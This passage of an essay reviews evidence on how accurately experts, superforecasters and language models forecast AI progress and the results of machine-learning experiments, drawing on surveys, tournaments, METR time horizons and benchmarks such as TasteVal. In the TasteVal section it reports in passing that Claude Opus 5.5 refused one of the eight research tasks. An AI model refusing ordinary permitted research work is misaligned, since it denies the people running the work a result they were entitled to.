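| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Both questions, one about all tasks and the other about all jobs, require machines to work unaided, and to do so better and more cheaply than human workers. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two forecast dates should be close together, but they were more than sixty years apart in every survey. Grace and colleagues don't know why. People were asked about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before they were asked about all jobs, and the earlier questions may have made them think of more obstacles.

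The question's format also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave a probability for each year in a list, while the others gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. In 2023, the group given years forecast a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 34 years, while the group given probabilities forecast the same chance within 17 years. That gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT came out. The format would have had little effect if researchers had a firm idea of what was coming.

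The experts' forecasts for particular tasks are easier to check, because some of the dates have passed. In 2023 each respondent forecast when four of 39 tasks would become possible, which gave about 250 forecasts per task. If the median dates are right on average, about half of the tasks should become possible before their median date.

A 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence judged the 2016 forecasts reasonably good by this standard. Progress was slower than the researchers had expected in games and robotics, and faster in language, including programming. The 2022 forecasts were worse. Respondents thought it would take years before a model could write a good essay for a high-school history class or answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 did such things within months. Even then, researchers revised their dates only a little. For the 32 tasks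 in both of the later surveys, the date by which they gave a task an even chance of being achieved moved earlier by an average of one year, and for 11 tasks it moved later.

Scoring these answers takes some judgment. AI Impacts defined feasible tasks as those that one of the best-funded laboratories could do within a year if it chose to, and outsiders can't observe that. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar survey from 2019, in which researchers asked when somebody would achieve each milestone and make it public, which is easier to check. Neither survey included superforecasters, so the results can't show whether they forecast better than experts.

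### Steinhardt's contest

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters at the forecasting company Hypermind predicted the best scores that any model would reach by June 2022. They forecast two benchmarks, the MMLU exam questions and MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests. Planned Obsolescence gives the results:

| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
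|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | about 7% | 13% | 50% |

The superforecasters had considered any score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. Steinhardt, the only practitioner with a recorded opinion, did worse than these outsiders because he had expected even slower progress. He believed that most of his colleagues expected less progress than he did.

Extending the trend line for model size would not have improved the forecasts. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" found that accuracy rose slowly with model size, and argued that substantial progress would require better algorithms. Google's Minerva, which scored 50%, was a very large model, but it also had extra training on mathematical text, and its final answer was the most common one among many attempts. The MATH paper may therefore have been right that size alone would not be enough, but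 better methods arrived much sooner than the forecasters expected.

In mid-2022 Steinhardt estimated how likely different scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks were for July 2023. The actual scores fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, where the 50th would be the middle. These forecasts were much more accurate than his earlier one. He may have learned from that miss, but two benchmarks are too few to rule out luck.

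### The persuasion tournament

A larger comparison began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in roughly equal numbers. For four months they forecast questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, debated them and revised their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the 172 questions to have known answers. On four questions about AI, the two groups had given these probabilities to what later happened:

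| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups thought these outcomes unlikely, but the experts came closer on all four. If the outcomes were independent, one could multiply each group's probabilities together, and the experts' forecast would be about 65 times as good. But general improvements in language models contributed to all four, so they are more like a single event. If they are counted as one event, the experts' forecast was about 2.5 times as good.

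The experts' advantage disappeared when the institute scored all 38 questions together. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two mechanical rules, expecting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everybody's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not enough to show an advantage over extending the trend.

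The success of the rules is weaker evidence for trend lines in AI than it seems. The institute attributes this success partly to the many questions about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmarks change quickly, and a forecast of no change in AI after 2022 would have missed all four outcomes in the table.

Few AI specialists answered the tournament's questions about AI spending and efficiency, so Rose Hadshar's analysis of those questions had to combine several kinds of expert. About a third of the combined group were experts in other fields, so the tournament tests the sceptical claim about practitioners only roughly.

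### Expert panels since 2025

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began questioning a panel of experts every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people who work in the AI industry. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the predictions of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists showed no systematic differences. Since their forecasts were so similar, computer scientists can't have been noticeably more accurate than economists on these questions. The median expert expected faster progress than the public did, but much slower progress than the leaders of the largest AI companies did.

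The panel's questions can be misread. The institute corrected its account of one result after readers objected that panelists had been forecasting what the panel would later believe rather than the event itself.

The Millennium Prize problems are seven problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, at least one of them. Their median was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. On 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe the flow of fluids. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* (2026) covers the dispute that followed. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, solving a Millennium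 Prize problem was one of only six tasks that researchers gave AI less than an even chance of doing within ten years.

Many of the panelists who gave low forecasts pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award. Others doubted the technology itself, arguing that such problems need deep new concepts that current models could not produce. Some panelists with high forecasts relied on a public remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems. They were right about the timing, although a different company published first.

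The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, tests how well AI models and people estimate the probabilities of future events. Lower scores are better. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so a straight trend line would close the gap of 0.020 in about fifteen months. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

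In February 2026 the institute published the panel's forecasts of when AI would beat superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters predicted 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2033. In July the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the models had probably matched superforecasters.

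The trend line came closest. The superforecasters did better than the experts, although the experts had done better on AI in the 2022 tournament. But beating superforecasters is harder than matching them, so the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts may eventually look better than they do now. The institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and has had to estimate how they would do on newer questions.

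### A year of close forecasts

Some people forecast AI progress in 2025 quite accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest. Almost three quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less, and most expected rapid progress.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
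|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

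(OpenAI's o3 raised several of the starting scores while the survey was open, so some respondents had better information than others.)

The median benchmark forecasts were very good compared with the 2021 forecasts. Epoch AI suggests that the Cybench forecast was too low partly because some respondents didn't extend the existing trend, and partly because they expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate, so a year of benchmark scores did little to settle their disagreement about when it will arrive.

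The revenue forecast was much worse. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold. Even people who expected very fast progress and predicted the benchmarks well underestimated how much customers would pay for the models.

### METR's line of task lengths

The most widely quoted trend in AI forecasting comes from METR. Its staff collect software tasks, time or estimate how long skilled people need for each, and have AI models attempt them. For each model, they fit a curve of success against task length, then find the length at which the model succeeds half the time, which they call its time horizon.

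METR found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years, reaching about an hour in March 2025. Live Science's *AI can handle tasks twice as complex every few months* reported that, if the trend continued, by 2032 AI could do software development that takes a person a month.

That line soon turned out to be too low. Extended from one hour in March 2025, it reaches about 3 hours in February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, was 12 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do some of METR's hardest tasks. Even 5 hours is above the line.

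Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) puts the doubling time during 2025 at roughly 3.5 months. Its author, who studies AI systems professionally, had underestimated the models of late 2025 and then underestimated the next ones too. In November 2026, METR itself gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

Forecasts from a trend line depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. Going from a time horizon of one hour to one working month (167 hours) requires 7.4 doublings. That would take four years and four months if the horizon doubles every seven months, but only a little over two years if it doubles every 3.6 months. Anyone extending the line therefore still has to judge whether to use the six-year trend or the more recent one.

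The expert panel's answers in spring 2026 look as if its members had chosen the older trend. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists predicted the longest tasks that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours:

| Source of the forecast | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
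|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours |
| Experts | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| Line, doubling every 7 months | 3.4 hours |
| Line, doubling every 3.5 months | 7.9 hours |

(The two lines are simple calculations from the 1.5 hours.) On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. That result passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the others, with more than seven months of the year left. The experts did no better here than the superforecasters, and both groups did about as well as a simple, outdated trend line.

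### Benchmark tasks and real work

A correct forecast of METR's time horizon can still mislead people about what AI can do in an office. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too artificial and that METR timed too few people, from too narrow a circle. A computer scores every task, which favours tasks with a clear right answer. The tasks don't involve working with other AI agents, seldom require economising on a limited resource, and rarely carry a penalty for mistakes. METR itself lists these differences from real work. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) also reports that METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks.

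These criticisms don't by themselves show that the trend fails to hold for real work. If real tasks were always ten times harder for AI than test tasks of the same length, the line for real work would be lower but just as steep, and AI would reach each level a fixed time later. The forecast would change much more than that only if AI were improving at a different rate on real work.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) used data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and found that the tasks models could complete were much shorter in this work than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that models completed 80% of the time also grew far more slowly from June to October than one would expect from METR's trend. This record covers only a few months at one company, but it comes from actual work, which the benchmark only imitates. Revenue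 in 2025, however, was almost twice what forecasters had expected. Customers may have found the models useful for many short tasks even where the models failed at long ones.

### Forecasting compute itself

The sceptic asks what will happen if compute doubles, but the forecasters in these surveys and tournaments mostly predicted what would happen by a certain date. To do that, they also had to guess how much compute companies would use by then and how much the companies' methods would improve. METR's line also has the date on its horizontal axis, so it combines the effects of more compute and better methods.

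In a 2018 analysis quoted by AI Impacts, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every 18 months, the usual pace for computer chips, would have produced only a 12-fold increase.

*On AI and Compute*, a 2019 forum essay, discusses two reasons for caution from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Ryan Carey noted that compute was growing far faster than its price was falling, so most of the growth came from companies spending more. Even Google or Amazon could keep this up for only about another two and a half years. Ben Garfinkel argued that if recent progress had required so much extra compute, people should lower their expectations of what adding more would achieve.

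The trend ended even sooner than Carey's limit. The essay puts AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of October 2017, at about 10²³ FLOP. Doubling that every 3.5 months gives almost 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by May 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3. GPT-3 used 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 150 times less. Carey needed to know only about prices and budgets, not neural networks. Garfinkel's argument looks worse in hindsight, because GPT-3 and its successors gained many abilities from additional compute.

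Participants in the 2022 tournament made the opposite mistake. Some noted, according to Hadshar's summary of their reasoning, that the largest training runs had cost around $10 million for several years. The median forecast for the most expensive run by the end of 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million. According to Planned Obsolescence, both groups expected only $100 million to $180 million for 2030. Discussion apparently made the experts less accurate. A reader who looked up the details commented on the post that they had started with much higher forecasts and lowered them afterward.

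One team of participants concluded from Chinchilla that companies would build smaller models and use less compute in the near term. But the Chinchilla rule is for dividing a given compute budget between model size and training data, so forecasters can't use it to predict how large the budget will be.

An earlier contest on the public forecasting site Metaculus comes closest to separating forecasts of compute from forecasts of its effects. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that participants overestimated the growth of compute and underestimated progress on benchmarks. Together, these errors suggest that they expected too little from a given amount of compute, though better methods could explain the whole difference. Prieto could score 69 of the 111 questions. About 70% of the forecasts were better than spreading probability evenly over the possible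 answers. The average score was 0.70, against 2.17 for all comparable questions on the site, so either AI is harder to forecast than most subjects or these questions were unusually difficult.

Rapid progress can also have causes other than compute. METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) that METR ruled out additional computing power as the cause. METR attributed about 80% of the increase to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, but Anthropic removed most of the supporting argument from the published version.

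Specialists outside the company had expected less. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a factor of at least 1.5. That was closer, but Anthropic's staff were estimating something that had already happened and could see test results for the company's unreleased models.

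## Predicting the result of a single experiment

Predicting the result of a single experiment involves less guesswork than forecasting the progress of a whole field. An engineer who proposes a change to a working training method can test whether it helps. If practitioners understood training deeply, they should often know the result before running the test.

### Choosing between two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested how well 25 researchers in language processing could predict experimental results. (This is a different Wen from the one who compared optimizers.) They collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. Both ideas in a pair had been tested on the same three or more benchmarks, and the one that won on more of them counted as better.

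The researchers read summaries that left out the results, then predicted the winner of each pair. They judged 45 pairs across five topics: long texts, alignment (making models behave as intended), reasoning, agents and efficiency. Each topic had five researchers, who spent about nine minutes on each pair. They had written an average of 18.6 papers each, and 68% had published on the topic they were judging.

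| Who chose | Pairs right, out of 45 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the five researchers | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best researcher in each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained language model system | 29 | 64.4% |

A coin toss between two options is right 50% of the time, so the majority vote did no better than chance. But 45 pairs is a small sample. Coin tosses would get between 16 and 29 pairs right about 96% of the time, so even the language model's score is only at the edge of what chance would usually produce. The researchers' true accuracy could plausibly be as high as 63%.

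The 60% for the best researchers is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because Wen's team picked them after seeing their results on these same pairs. If five people tossed coins for nine pairs, the luckiest would get about 69% right on average. The researchers' individual choices matched the majority 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected from five people tossing coins.

The language model system was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that could search earlier papers and had trained on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs. It judged each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and scored only if it was right both times, so independent random guesses would have scored 25%. On the full set of 1,585 pairs it scored 77%, compared with about 52% before it trained on those outcomes. Training it to write out its reasoning before answering left it at about 48%, so it apparently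 learned from seeing many results and not from the arguments it could produce for its choices.

The test was hard on the researchers in some ways. Published comparisons usually leave out the bad ideas that practitioners reject every day, so the remaining choices are closer. The researchers also could not try out the ideas, which took specialists an average of 103 hours per idea for a separate, unpublished set.

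The researchers also gave no confidence ratings, so we can't tell whether they knew when they were guessing. Experts in the natural sciences seem to know this quite well. *SciPredict* (2026) reports that they predicted about 20% of experimental outcomes correctly, but were right 80% of the time on questions they considered predictable and 5% on those they considered unpredictable. If deep learning practitioners are similar, their average could be near chance even though a useful minority of their predictions are confident and correct.

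### Predicting how much a change will help

Most later tests of this kind have used language models instead of people. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), two models without special training picked the better of two machine-learning programs 61.5% and 58.8% of the time. Both did modestly better than chance, and with 18,438 comparisons the difference is very unlikely to be luck. Always choosing the more complex program was right only 50.8% of the time.

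An engineer deciding what to run next also wants to know how large the effect will be. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five language models to predict the score after each of 269 changes to programs for eight small tasks, such as detecting abusive comments and estimating taxi fares. Language models had proposed the changes in separate runs. Half the changes were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Each predicting model was given the program, its current score and the exact edit.

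The main measure was R², which is 1 if predictions and results lie exactly on a straight line and 0 if they are unrelated. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an R² of 0.49, so its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results. It got the direction of the change right 82% of the time. The weakest model, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13 and got the direction right 69% of the time.

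Prediction accuracy depended heavily on the task. Opus's predictions had an R² of 0.94 for abusive comments but only 0.39 for naming dog breeds. In one dog-breed experiment, GPT-6 Astra proposed a much stronger penalty on large weights in the starting classifier and expected it to hurt performance. Opus also predicted a large drop in the score, but the score rose substantially.

Bansal and colleagues found that every model underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus had predicted about 1.2 on average. Some underestimation is sensible, since a forecaster can't tell in advance which changes will have extreme results. But the same figures imply that when Opus predicted an effect of one standard deviation, the actual effect averaged about 0.8 (0.49 divided by 0.61, the slope of the fitted line), so by this measure its predictions were slightly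 too extreme.

Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so some of the variation that the models failed to predict was random, and nobody knows what score a perfect predictor would get. They didn't test people on the same changes.

### How much foresight comes from past results

A practitioner who predicts an experiment correctly may be remembering similar ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, measured how much such memories help, using records of 2,653 experiments on training and running language models. They asked a model to predict the effects of new changes and compared the predicted ranking with the real one using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

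Across five kinds of experiment, the average correlation was 0.506 when the model had only its general knowledge and 0.774 when it could also read the results of earlier experiments of the same kind. They examined one kind, the pretraining of a model with 100 million parameters, more closely:

| Condition | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Best of 13 models, without records | 0.621 |
| Worst of 13 models, with records | 0.638 |
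| One model, little reasoning, without records | 0.609 |
| Same model, maximum reasoning, without records | 0.648 |
| Same model, little reasoning, with records | 0.892 |

Access to the records improved predictions more than a better model or more reasoning time did. If people are similar, a newcomer with a laboratory's records could predict its next experiment better than an expert without them. This is only a weak reason to doubt practitioners' predictions, since practitioners usually have the records.

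General knowledge still helps when the records come from other projects. One proposed change was a variant of the Muon optimizer. A simple statistical method that looked up similar changes in other projects predicted an improvement, because Muon had usually helped there. But this project already used Muon, and the variant made its model worse. A language model with no records predicted this result almost exactly.

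Records of past experiments also go out of date. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained a model to propose changes to other models' training and rewarded it according to predicted gains. As the proposals moved away from the experiments on record, a predictor with a fixed set of records became worse than random at ranking them. When the team regularly ran some of the highest-rated proposals and added the results to the records, the predictor stayed mostly accurate. A practitioner whose experience comes from last year's methods may face the same problem, though nobody has measured this in people.

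Lin and colleagues also tested changes proposed by GPT-6-sol, a strong general-purpose model. Its proposals for ordinary language models made the loss worse 52.5% of the time. When it could consult 300 earlier results, that share fell to 29.6%.

### Expertise as skill in testing

Practitioners can reply that their expertise lies in designing small tests and extrapolating from them, and that they don't claim to know results in advance. The Hugging Face team that trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 11 trillion tokens takes this position in its guide, *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). The team says that reasoning alone isn't enough and that developers should never change anything without first testing that it helps. In one of its examples, training on scientific papers doesn't produce better models and can even make small ones worse, although the papers look like the best possible text.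 The reason is apparently that their style is so narrow.

Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* gives similar advice. It recommends spending most of the time on understanding the problem, and adopting a change only on strong evidence, which one lucky run can't provide. Designing a fair test also takes knowledge. An engineer testing whether a deeper network is better has to tune the learning rate separately for each depth, or she may only learn which network suits the old setting. Google's *deep learning tuning playbook* still describes deep learning as being in its infancy as an engineering discipline, and calls its own advice opinion.

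In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) directly measured experimental skill. They hired 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and compared them with 20 language models on eight research tasks, such as choosing text for pretraining. Each expert or language model decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate AI model wrote all the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used for training. At least two experts tried each task, and the best human attempt became the expert baseline.

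The result is a compute multiplier like the one for training methods, but applied to the researcher. If the best expert uses all 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model reaches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model ends with a lower score than the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score. For example, if the model needed all 40 hours to reach that score and the expert reached it after 10, the model's multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

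Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.30 and a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, had a multiplier of only 0.07. Opus's interval is wide because there were only eight tasks (Opus refused to do one of them) and the results varied greatly. But the human baseline was demanding, since it used the best attempt at each task, while Opus's score averaged several attempts. Opus could think for any length of time between experiments, within a limit of five days, yet an attempt cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

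The strongest human attempts were better at separating real improvements from chance. Those experts began by repeating the same training run to see how much its score varied, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another strong model, rarely repeated a run. This can mislead, because an engineer who tries twenty useless changes once each should expect the luckiest to look almost two standard deviations better than it is. The experts also usually changed one thing at a time, whereas Fable bundled several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through.

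In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments from these attempts, along with the earlier results in each attempt, and asked them to predict the next score. They divided each prediction's error by the average change between earlier scores. For example, if scores had changed by an average of 0.10 from one experiment to the next and a prediction missed by 0.04, the scaled error was 0.4.

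| Way of predicting | Average error |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last score | 0.608 |
| Repeat the best score so far | 0.561 |
| Halfway between the last-score rule and the noise floor | 0.41 |
| Noise floor | 0.211 |

Even a perfect predictor would make some error, because repeating an experiment gives a slightly different score. The team estimated this error, called the noise floor, by running 24 experiments nine times each. The best models' error is about halfway between the last-score rule's error and the noise floor. The test included only models, so we don't know whether the experts who ran such good experiments could have predicted their results.

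The best models seem to have improved more at running experiments than at predicting their results. Since December 2025 their compute multiplier has doubled about every three months, while their prediction error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year. The scales are too different for a strict comparison, and a small gain in prediction accuracy might save a lot of compute. Still, the difference fits the practitioners' view that one can get much better at running experiments without getting much better at predicting them.

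*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning about experiments with running them. An AI agent worked on 20 machine-learning tasks for 24 hours each, choosing at every step which of 15 proposed programs to run. Choosing at random gave an average score of 0.684, where 1 equals the best published result. Reasoning about the proposals raised the score to 0.711, and adding small pilot experiments raised it to 0.729, even though the pilots used some of the 24 hours. Running every proposal in full and keeping the best, without counting the extra time, gave 0.748. Reasoning alone therefore achieved about 42% of the gain from running every proposal, and reasoning with pilots achieved about 70%.

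These results support the practitioners' reply, but they don't fully answer the sceptic. Neither Wen's study nor TasteVal included people without training in the field, so the two studies can't show how much better experts are than laypeople. Small tests can also mislead, since the ranking of methods can change with scale. Hugging Face reports that some promising results from its small tests didn't carry over to larger models.

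### Discovering scaling laws automatically

None of these studies tests predictions about what happens if compute doubles. The closest work is on finding scaling laws automatically, where a program predicts the results of large training runs from small ones. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier AI system, SLDAgent, made such predictions better than established formulas devised by people. SLDAgent received the results of completed experiments in eight areas, then searched for both the form of the equation and the best way to fit it. So human experts may no longer have an advantage in choosing the curve once somebody has collected the measurements.

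Meng's team then made the task more like a practitioner's job. Eight AI systems received a list of possible experiments, each with a price that usually reflected the compute it had used. They chose which results to buy and when to stop, then proposed a formula. The team tested the formulas on larger runs that the systems couldn't buy. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average of those larger runs, and negative for worse ones.

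When the systems received every result for free, their median R² was between 0.72 and 0.75. When they had to choose which results to buy, the median fell to between 0.24 and 0.57, and the share of attempts that failed or did no better than predicting the average rose from 11% to 32%. Systems that bought all the results did about as well as when they got them for free, so the drop came from their choice of experiments. The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, chose well while typically spending only 4% of what the whole list would have cost.

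Most systems preferred experiments that needed little compute, which tend to be small and close together in scale. Two nearby points give a poor estimate of a line's slope, especially if they are noisy. With a fixed formula and a small compute budget, choosing experiments across the full range of compute usually gave better predictions than choosing those that needed the least compute first. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) also describes scaling-law projections as notoriously sensitive to such design choices, although two standard methods reliably predicted the best model size on its main language-model test.

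The second benchmark had no human comparison. Meng and colleagues also kept only problems that an ordinary power law fitted badly, so the scores don't measure how well the systems would do on an easy case, such as predicting the loss of a single family of models.

DeepSeek V4 Pro had to predict image-labelling errors for 22 combinations of network design and training goal. It obtained eight results for each of four combinations that needed little compute, but only two small-scale results for each of 14 others. It then used the same exponent for all the curves and extended some of them to 1,000 times the largest amount of data it had results for. Its R² was −10.8, far worse than predicting the average error every time. A few larger runs among the 14 could have tested whether the curves had the same exponent.
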